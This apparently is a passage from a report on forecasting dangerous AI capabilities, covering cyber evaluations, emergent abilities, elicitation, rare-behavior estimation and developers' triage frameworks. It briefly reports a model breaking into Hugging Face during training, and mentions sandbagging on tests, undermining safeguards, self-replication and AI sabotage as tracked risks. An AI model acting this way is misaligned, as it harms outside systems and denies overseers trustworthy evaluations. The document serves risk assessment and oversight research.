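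Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did better than even the faster trend implied. AISI has good evidence for this, but The Decoder reports that the models had saturated AISI's set of tasks, which left their exact level very uncertain.

AISI also tests whether models can attack simulated company networks, which takes many steps in sequence. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and also completed the attack on a second network, which no model had previously solved, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in three of ten attempts. An evaluator who had tested only the earlier version of Mythos Preview would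 have underestimated the newer one, even though both had the same name.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disagrees that there was a sudden jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026 and Mythos later scored 93, which the Forum considers close to the trend. This is a fair point about programming but weak evidence about hacking, which AISI measured directly. A jump would also hardly show on a benchmark so close to saturation.

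Skeptics have also questioned whether Mythos Preview was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their argument that GPT-5.5 is on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, there is less reason to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but the underestimate of the whole field looks more serious, because two companies had reached a similar level at about the same time.

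### People with AI and AI on its own

A trial of whether AI helps people hack gave results much like the laboratory trial's. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, between September 2025 and January 2026. AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a full simulated attack, and nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technically skilled participants' by 5.

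Most of the novices' benefit came in the early stages, as it did in the laboratory. Unlike the Active Site participants, these novices faced the models' safeguards. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial may therefore understate how much the models could help someone who got around the safeguards. It also used models from before the large improvements of 2026.

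An AI model that gives good advice in biology still needs a person to do the laboratory work, but one that can hack may be able to carry out an attack without a skilled or persistent human. High test scores are therefore likely to be a better guide to practical effect in hacking than in biology, and a forecaster who learned from the laboratory trial to discount them could be too slow to worry about cyber capabilities.

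Some real-world evidence supports this. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown software vulnerability found by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, reported discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Finding vulnerabilities can help defenders as well as attackers, so these numbers measure practical ability rather than harm.

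AISI's simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. The networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, partly because capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation. Until more evaluations include defenders, a forecast could be right about when a model will pass the existing tests and still be badly wrong about how it would perform against a well-defended company.

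## Experiments on detecting a capability before it appears

Forecasters usually have to judge models that don't exist yet, but evaluators can also experiment on existing ones, looking for early signs of an ability in smaller models, partial scores or short trials.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Developers train language models to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The prediction error, called the training loss, falls so regularly as they use more computation that they can estimate a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. Scores on particular tasks change much less regularly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and called them emergent. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero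 until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA models improved just as abruptly, but only at 68 billion.

A near-zero score can mislead people about what a larger model will do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM, a larger Google model of broadly the same design, later beat chance.

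In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. When they replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, they found mostly smooth improvement, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), though they accepted that some real jumps could exist. Wei and colleagues had already conceded that all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress on long answers.

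### Twenty correct steps in a row

Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. Raising its accuracy per step from 80 to 90 to 95 percent raises its chance of completing the task from about 1 to 12 to 36 percent.

When the model's success rate per step is below 80 percent, a pass-or-fail score shows almost no progress. At 70 percent per step, the model completes the task 0.08 percent of the time, and an evaluator who ran it 100 times would have a 92 percent chance of seeing no successes. An improvement from 50 to 70 percent per step is as large in percentage points as one from 70 to 90, but the score would barely change. An evaluator who dismissed the ability on that evidence could be doing so shortly before it became useful.

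Scoring each step of a task separately reveals progress much earlier than scoring only the whole task. It is less helpful for predicting how often a future model will finish the whole task, because small errors in the per-step forecast compound. If an evaluator expects 95 percent accuracy per step on a 20-step task and the true figure is between 93 and 97, the success rate could be between 23 and 54 percent. The evaluator also has to know what the steps are and whether the model can notice and fix its own mistakes.

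Finer scoring doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. Using a smoother measure, Wei and colleagues found hidden progress in small models on six tasks, but they couldn't predict from it how large a model would have to be before its ordinary score rose.

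Irregular progress seems to be common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved predictably as training loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, jumped, showed no trend or got worse. Small differences in method also affected the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose steadily in one study but went up and down in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. The paper counted only one simple kind of curve as predictable, so a more flexible method might find predictable improvement on more than 39 percent of the tasks.

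Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities emerged at different points in training depending on the random numbers a model started with. Larger models acquired them earlier and more often. A forecaster who knew a model's exact size and training data would therefore still be unsure when it would acquire an ability.

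### Predicting scores from many existing models

Developers usually train a model family in only three to five sizes, which is too few to show the shape of a steep curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined 77 models from 21 families. They collected each model's scores on standard tests and used principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarizing a table of scores with a few numbers per model. One number, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and three numbers accounted for about 97 percent. To predict performance on a harder task, they used only the weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve linking those three numbers to success on the task.

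In their main test, Ruan and colleagues used 47 models to predict the scores of 30 others trained with more computation. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both of which Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The curves predicted the sudden improvement well, and much better than curves based on training computation. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, which require a model to act over many rounds, using models that scored more than 10 points lower than GPT-4.

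They also tested the method on models that didn't exist when they made their predictions. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The curves for the emergent tasks remained accurate.

The method gives less warning than these results suggest, because an evaluator needs a new model's scores on the standard tests before predicting its score on the harder one. The prediction can save the cost of running the harder test but doesn't show when such a model will arrive. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a newer method that works with far more missing scores, predicting results on 133 benchmarks for 84 models from a table that is 77 percent empty. It concludes that Ruan and colleagues' approach is still better suited to predicting a stronger model's performance from weaker models alone.

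### Training a weaker model on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict an ability while every available model was still at or near chance. They fine-tuned weak models, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning let models beat chance at a higher training loss, while they were still weaker in general, and more examples made this happen earlier. They therefore fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples, recorded the loss at which each group began to improve, and extrapolated to estimate when models would improve with only the few examples a user might put in a prompt.

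Researchers used versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would begin to improve on four tests. All four predictions were close. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked.

| Test | Extra training computation predicted ahead | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times | 19 months |
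| GSM8K (school math problems) | 3.9 times | 18 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 11 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 8 months |

The warning times in months assume that developers double the computation in their largest training runs every nine months, which is an older estimate. The real warning would be shorter, because better training methods also improve models. The predictions failed beyond these distances, and one on GSM8K failed within the range. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had made predictions across a 1,000-fold increase in computation, but for abilities that models had already begun to show. Evaluators therefore get the least warning about abilities that haven't yet appeared.

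They also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of them. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without training a Llama 2 model of that size.

Neither team measured how often its method raises false alarms. Ruan and colleagues tested their method on tasks that stronger models could already do, and so did Snell and colleagues in the four tests they could check. These experiments show whether an evaluator can predict when an ability will appear, if it does appear. A fair test of false alarms would include abilities that larger models never acquired.

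### Partial solutions and internal signs

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made hard tests easier by giving models part of a worked solution. Even weak models could then solve some problems, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints became larger. The researchers fitted one curve to model size and hint size together, and used it to predict how a larger model would do without hints.

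On GSM8K, the researchers predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation as the largest model used for the forecast. Their prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9 percent, while an ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

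Ordinary extrapolation sometimes predicted scores that were too high, not just too low. Based on the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100 percent on a competition math test, but the model scored 12 percent. The shape of the curve is hard to infer from scores near zero, so extrapolating from them can produce false alarms as well as misses.

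The 1,000-fold prediction also had unusually good conditions. The researchers trained several copies of most of the smaller models and averaged the results. With one copy of each, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. For this prediction, the hints came from a second, stronger model that could see the full solution and influenced each word the weaker model chose. An evaluator studying a new dangerous capability may not have worked solutions or a suitable stronger model.

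Changes inside a model can also signal that a capability is about to appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small models on artificial languages until they learned to recognize a repeated sequence and copy what came next. Before this ability appears, the model develops a component that attends to the previous word. In 30 training runs, the component's strength crossed a fixed threshold about 975 steps, or 15 percent of the run, before the ability appeared. Howe then settled on a forecasting rule before applying it to ten new runs of a wider model. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten.

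Of these experiments, only Howe's measured false alarms. It used models that could not acquire the ability because their training data contained no repetition. None of the ten models trained on a simple language set off the alarm, but all ten trained on a language where the previous word was useful for other reasons did. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in copying, eliminated those false alarms. The results are encouraging, but they concern one simple ability whose internal precursor researchers already knew.

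### Estimating rare behavior from a small sample

A model may have a dangerous ability but show it only rarely. If one query in 10,000 produces dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 queries will find none about 90 percent of the time. A company that answers a million such queries will produce the instructions about 100 times.

A query that seems safe can still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured this chance for each query in a small sample, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest to estimate the highest risk in a larger sample. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer one time in 10⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in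 queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then produce a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60.

One experiment tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of cases. Across all sample sizes tested, its forecasts of the single riskiest query were that close 72 percent of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, so it leaned toward false alarms. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, underestimated the risk in 72 percent.

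The longest forecasts extrapolated from 100 queries to 500,000, a 5,000-fold increase, and real use can involve a much larger increase. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large samples from the same source. They didn't test what happens when attackers change their approach after seeing how a model responds. Such changes could make the forecasts much too low.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure the risk of each query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. It also shows that a single answer can be misleading. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

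An automated judge graded the answers. If it wrongly called one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, it would flag 63 percent of the requests after 10,000 attempts at each, even if every answer were harmless. But the same procedure flagged only 18 percent of the requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B. Most of the increase for Llama was therefore real, unless the judge made far more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

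### The same model with different scores

Repeated sampling is one form of elicitation. A test with weak elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so it tends to miss capabilities the model has.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with two different setups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The model solved about 33 percent of the tasks with a simple set of tools and instructions, and 62.2 percent with the best publicly known setup. The paper extrapolated both kinds of score and predicted that models would reach 90 percent around March 2026 with the best setup, but only in January 2028 with the simple one, almost two years later.

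The forecasts for January 2026 come from extrapolating users' ratings of new models and converting the result into a benchmark score. The table compares them with the best results at the end of 2025, as collected by Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Forecast, weak elicitation | Forecast, strong elicitation | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
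| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecasts that assumed weak elicitation were all far too low. Those that assumed strong elicitation were slightly too high for programming and 16 points too low for hacking. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for a new trend of letting models use more computation while answering, which may explain some of the shortfall. The comparison is rough because the best results came from different setups.

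Testing prompts on small models can also mislead. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to reason step by step before answering worked better than ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. An evaluator who dropped the method after trying it on smaller models would have tested the larger ones with too weak a prompt.

### Scores that are too high

Other problems make a model look more capable than it is. If test questions leak into the training data, the model may remember the answers. A model that can solve 40 percent of a test's problems but has also memorized a random fifth of all the answers will score about 52 percent. If more questions leak before the next model is trained, its score will rise even if its ability stays the same, and an evaluator who extrapolates the trend will overestimate what later models can do.

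Training on similar questions can have much the same effect as a leak. After fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues' models beat chance on tests they otherwise failed. This was a useful early sign, but an evaluator who didn't know about the extra training could mistake a narrow improvement for a general one. Some of the gain may require little skill. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training examples scores 2.6 percent.

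Test tasks can also be easier than real work. Pimpale and colleagues chose benchmarks whose solutions are easy to check, but much professional work can't be checked quickly. The best setups for SWE-bench Verified also included instructions suited to it, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing a test. Some of the gain from 33 to 62.2 percent might therefore disappear on less familiar tasks.

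Searching too hard for a dangerous behavior has a similar drawback. Jones and colleagues point out that an evaluator who optimizes prompts to produce a harmful answer may find a prompt so rare that it would never occur in practice. The same search can also miss a real danger if it looks at the wrong kind of prompt. Searching harder makes evaluators less likely to underestimate a model, but they also need to ask whether a real user could get the same result.

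### Abilities that nobody has named

In all these methods, someone has to decide which ability to look for. Ruan and colleagues needed scores on the harder task from weaker models, while Snell and colleagues needed examples for fine-tuning. Jones and colleagues had to define a harmful answer before they could estimate how often one would appear.

Wei and colleagues suggest watching tasks that even the largest models can't do. In 2022, BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, contained dozens of them. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it covers only abilities that someone has already written a test for.

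A model's general ability might give a vaguer warning. One number accounts for most of the variation across standard tests, so a large rise in it is a reason to expect that a model can do things its predecessors couldn't. But an evaluator can't infer from it what those things are, or whether any of them is dangerous.

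## What the errors imply for triage and early warning

Evaluators who can't tell which capabilities will matter still have to decide how readily to investigate them. The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each error does.

### When an investigation is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a capability matters, and *C* the cost of a needless investigation. Let *M* be the net loss from a miss, which is the harm that an investigation would have prevented minus the cost of investigating. An evaluator who investigates has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the work goes to waste only if the capability doesn't matter. An evaluator who dismisses the capability has an expected loss of *pM*. Investigating is better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

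*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold for investigating a capability is a 1 percent chance that it will matter. Evaluators who follow this rule are right to investigate capabilities that barely pass the threshold, even though they will find nothing important in about 99 of every 100.

Suppose 5 of 100 candidates matter. A strict evaluator has 70 percent sensitivity and 73 percent specificity, roughly the figures for the British drug-warning system. A lenient evaluator has 95 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity.

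| Policy | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | Cheapest if one miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 5 | 0 | Under 7 investigations |
| Strict evaluator | 1.5 | 25.7 | 7 to 17 |
| Lenient evaluator | 0.25 | 47.5 | 17 to 190 |
| Investigate everything | 0 | 95 | Over 190 |

Moving from the strict evaluator to the lenient one prevents 1.25 misses and adds about 22 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is worse than about 17 needless investigations. The choice depends on what share of the roughly 23 extra flags prove important, not on each evaluator's overall positive predictive value, which is 9 percent for the lenient one and 12 percent for the strict one. Of the extra flags, 5.4 percent prove important, which equals the threshold *C* / (*C* + *M*) when a miss is 17.5 times as bad as a needless investigation.

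The answer also depends on the base rate. If only one of the 100 candidates mattered, the same change would prevent 0.25 misses on average and add about 23 false alarms. It would then be worthwhile only if a miss were worse than having to do 91 investigations.

A team that can afford only ten investigations can't use the threshold directly. It should rank the candidates by how much harm it expects each investigation to prevent per dollar, then work down the list. A very dangerous capability can therefore rank below a less dangerous one if nobody could act on the finding.

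### What nobody knows about the inputs

For AI, the least certain input is *M*. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough investigation costs $10 million and that a missed capability would certainly lead to $100 billion in preventable damage, close to OpenAI's bar for severe harm. The threshold would be 0.01 percent. If the missed capability had only a 1 percent chance of leading to that damage, *M* would be about $1 billion and the threshold about 1 percent. That is a hundredfold difference, and nobody has measured how likely a missed capability is to lead to such damage.

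The probability *p* is not much better known. Forecasts about AI and biology have erred in both directions, and an evaluator may be confident that a model lacks an ability only because the elicitation was weak. Outsiders also don't know the sensitivity or specificity of any leading developer's triage, so they can't fill in the table above with real figures.

Even so, the rule can settle some cases without agreement on precise estimates. If people agree that a capability has at least a 5 percent chance of mattering, and that missing it would be at least 100 times as bad as checking it needlessly, they should check it.

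### How developers choose what to track

OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a list of criteria rather than a probability threshold of this kind. A Tracked Category must meet every criterion, including measurability, so a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure doesn't qualify even if it is likely. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in its Research Categories, which include a model's ability to deliberately underperform in tests and to undermine its safeguards. Either ability could make other test results misleading.

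The Research Categories are also the main way for OpenAI to reconsider a capability it doesn't track. The company promises to review each category periodically, and its internal advisory group can then recommend changes. The framework lists promotion to a Tracked Category as a possible response for one of them, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. The framework doesn't give a schedule for these reviews or state how much evidence a promotion would require.

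For the capabilities it tracks, OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have reached a danger threshold. If a model scores below these levels, the advisory group may recommend no further action. A "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating requires them during development too. OpenAI may also have to reassess an existing model when it changes how people can use the model, for example by allowing fine-tuning.

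Two leading AI developers can triage the same dangers differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds in four areas: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, which is one of OpenAI's three tracked categories. This difference doesn't prove that either company is wrong, and Anthropic notes that its policy leaves out some risks it considers important.

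Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. In each report, Anthropic must explain how it chose which risks to assess, but it doesn't have to list the ones it considered and dismissed.

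A flag also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

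Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, limits which risks a company can dismiss. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, whatever their own criteria imply: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

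### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to stop tracking persuasion is a useful test of the threshold rule because the company gave its reasons. It said the risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm and many of them needed society-wide solutions. It also pointed to its existing rules against political manipulation and its investigations of misuse, and said it would keep studying how persuasive its models were.

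In terms of the rule, OpenAI was arguing that *M* is small. It claimed that the harms would fall short of its bar and that testing a model before release would prevent few of them. The second claim is reasonable for covert propaganda campaigns, which a company may detect more easily by monitoring how people use a model than by testing it. But testing could also show the company how closely it needs to monitor use.

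Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the decision unconvincing. He pointed out that the "Critical" level in OpenAI's earlier framework described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm, for instance by talking officials or engineers into disabling protections. Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI's o3 model about the argument, and its response recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category.

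That seems right. OpenAI intended to go on studying persuasion anyway, so keeping it as a Research Category would have taken little extra work and guaranteed a periodic review. Instead, OpenAI left it off both lists.

Removing the persuasion rating also made the decision harder to check, because it left the AI Digest survey's question about persuasion unresolved. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent had given a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise the rating from medium to high during 2025. A higher rating would have been evidence that the capability was growing, though it would not have meant that severe harm was likely.

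OpenAI included manipulation again in 2026, in the governance framework it wrote to meet its obligations under California law and the EU Code. It describes its approach as exploratory, and has set danger levels for the other three risks but not for this one. It still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI apparently restored the category because outside rules required it, rather than because a scheduled retest found something new. Google DeepMind had already added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

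### A threshold met on expectation

Waiting for proof can also produce a miss, at least for a while. Anthropic designed its threshold for AI-accelerated research to avoid this. The threshold is met if the company observes *or expects* AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. If a year at that earlier pace brought a ninefold increase in the effective resources behind a model, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold increase, because it would contain two ninefold steps. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the change.

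*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic changed its account of this risk in documents for investors. On October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

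The figures from the summer show why observation alone was a poor trigger. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

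No available measurement was precise enough to show whether Anthropic's models had begun improving twice as fast. METR later estimated that they were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If Anthropic had waited until the whole range was above two, it would not have acted until the estimate reached about 3.1, assuming the same proportional error. With roughly even odds that the rate had more than doubled, the threshold rule favors acting whenever a miss would do more harm than a false alarm.

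One drawback of acting on expectations is that outsiders can't easily check them. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A published forecast with a number and a date would let people check later whether the flag had been a false alarm, and might reveal less than the underlying data.

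METR raised a different problem in an October 2026 review of the same report's section on misalignment, which is the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

A reassuring test result is weak evidence of safety when the test's sensitivity is in doubt. Suppose evaluators start with a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a test finds nothing. The chance falls to about 0.6 percent if the test detects 95 percent of dangerous models, but only to about 5 percent if it detects half of them, which could still be well above the threshold for investigating further.

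### Remedies that developers already use

Developers have some experience with three remedies: lightweight screening, repeated testing and precautionary safeguards. No controlled study has tested any of them in AI, so the evidence consists of a few cases and some arithmetic.

Quick screening works best when the first test is lenient. Suppose evaluators give all 100 candidates in the earlier example a quick test with the lenient evaluator's error rates, then give the flagged candidates a second test with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. If the two tests make independent errors, about 14 candidates will go on to a full investigation, and the expected number of misses is 0.7. The strict evaluator sent 29 candidates to a full investigation and missed an average of 1.5. Two imperfect tests can therefore reduce both misses and false alarms, as long as the tests take little effort.

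Independence matters a great deal because, if both tests use the same weak prompts, the second will tend to miss whatever the first missed. A later test also can't recover a capability that the quick test dismissed. OpenAI follows this two-stage design by running automated tests before its "deep dives". It aims for tests with both high precision (positive predictive value) and high recall (sensitivity), but its framework gives no estimate of how close they come.

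OpenAI now also monitors its own models in stages. After one of them broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a system in which simple detectors check every piece of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more resource-intensive automated investigators. Before the incident, the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. This earlier approach was a form of triage, and the incident showed the harm that can result from leaving work considered safer unmonitored.

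Retesting on a schedule limits how long a miss can last, but testing more often may lower the quality of each test. Anthropic originally had to repeat its evaluations every three months, according to the published history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

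If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a test result will be too low by a factor of about 1.6 after three months and 2.4 after six. A sensible compromise is to run quick tests often and thorough ones less often, with an extra round whenever a much stronger model or a better elicitation method appears. Anthropic's current rules for extra analyses come close to requiring that extra round for stronger models. But they concern risks that the company already tracks, so a dismissed capability could go without a retest indefinitely.

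The third remedy is to add safeguards whenever evaluators can't rule out a danger. OpenAI did this with Astra, then unreleased. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. It tightened security, paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold.

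In this case the early flag was correct, and waiting for confirmation would have delayed the new safeguards by about 25 days. But this is a single case, and OpenAI made both judgments itself. A company that used the same rule for years would presumably have some false alarms.

The rule also becomes less selective as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was finding it harder to rule out its automated-research threshold with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is reasonable when the precaution is a report. For a long pause, evaluators would need to estimate how likely the danger was, because they might eventually be unable to rule it out for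 any new model.

### Proposals without a record in AI

None of these remedies shows how many important capabilities an evaluator has dismissed. Evaluators could estimate that number by studying a random sample of dismissed capabilities as thoroughly as the ones they flag. Neither OpenAI's frameworks nor Anthropic's policy requires this.

The strict evaluator in the example dismisses about 71 candidates per round, of which 1.5 matter on average, so an audit of ten dismissals would find no misses about four times in five. After ten similar rounds, the evaluator would have checked 100 dismissals and would have had about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one miss. The audits would add about a third to the work of the 29 investigations in each round.

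Evaluators could learn more for the same money by auditing borderline dismissals more often than obvious ones, then correcting for the uneven sampling when they estimate the total number of mistaken dismissals. They would still need to audit a few obvious ones, because capabilities in any blind spot they have may look obviously unimportant to them.

An audit also can't include capabilities that nobody listed. Outside researchers could help by compiling their own lists without seeing the company's. The overlap between two such lists would give a rough idea of how much both had left out, although people with similar training might overlook the same things.

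Developers could also set a date for retesting each capability they dismiss, and record the reason for the dismissal and the probability that it is wrong. If evaluators dismissed a capability because models were too unreliable or too expensive, they could retest it once the success rate rose above a stated level or the price fell below one. OpenAI's periodic reviews of its Research Categories are the closest existing practice.

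Publishing the number of misses would help outsiders judge a company's evaluations. But publishing only that number would reward companies for not rechecking their dismissals, since a company that never rechecked any would report no misses. Companies should also publish how many capabilities they dismissed, how many of those they rechecked, and how they chose which ones to recheck. They should report false alarms in the same way, since otherwise a company could improve its record by flagging everything.

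A detailed list of dismissed dangers might give attackers ideas or reveal trade secrets. External reviewers could check the full list in private and publish only the totals. Anthropic has agreed to give external reviewers nearly unredacted risk reports in some circumstances, and lets them comment publicly on whether its redactions are reasonable. It has also admitted that it recognized an earlier acceleration too late, which is the sort of information such a record would contain, but it gave no date or count.

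### Too many alarms

A common objection to flagging more capabilities is that people will stop paying attention to the flags. In the example, the lenient evaluator flags 95 percent of the important capabilities and the strict one flags 70 percent. If staff acted on all of the strict evaluator's flags, but the extra false alarms made them act on fewer than about 74 percent of the lenient one's, they would act on fewer important capabilities with the lenient evaluator.

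Health agencies have more experience with early warning than AI forecasters do. They watch emergency-room complaints, ambulance calls and online searches for early signs of an outbreak. Zhang (2026), in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, combined results from studies of such systems and estimated that they detected 91 percent of outbreaks, but that nearly two-thirds of their alarms were false (a positive predictive value of 0.36).

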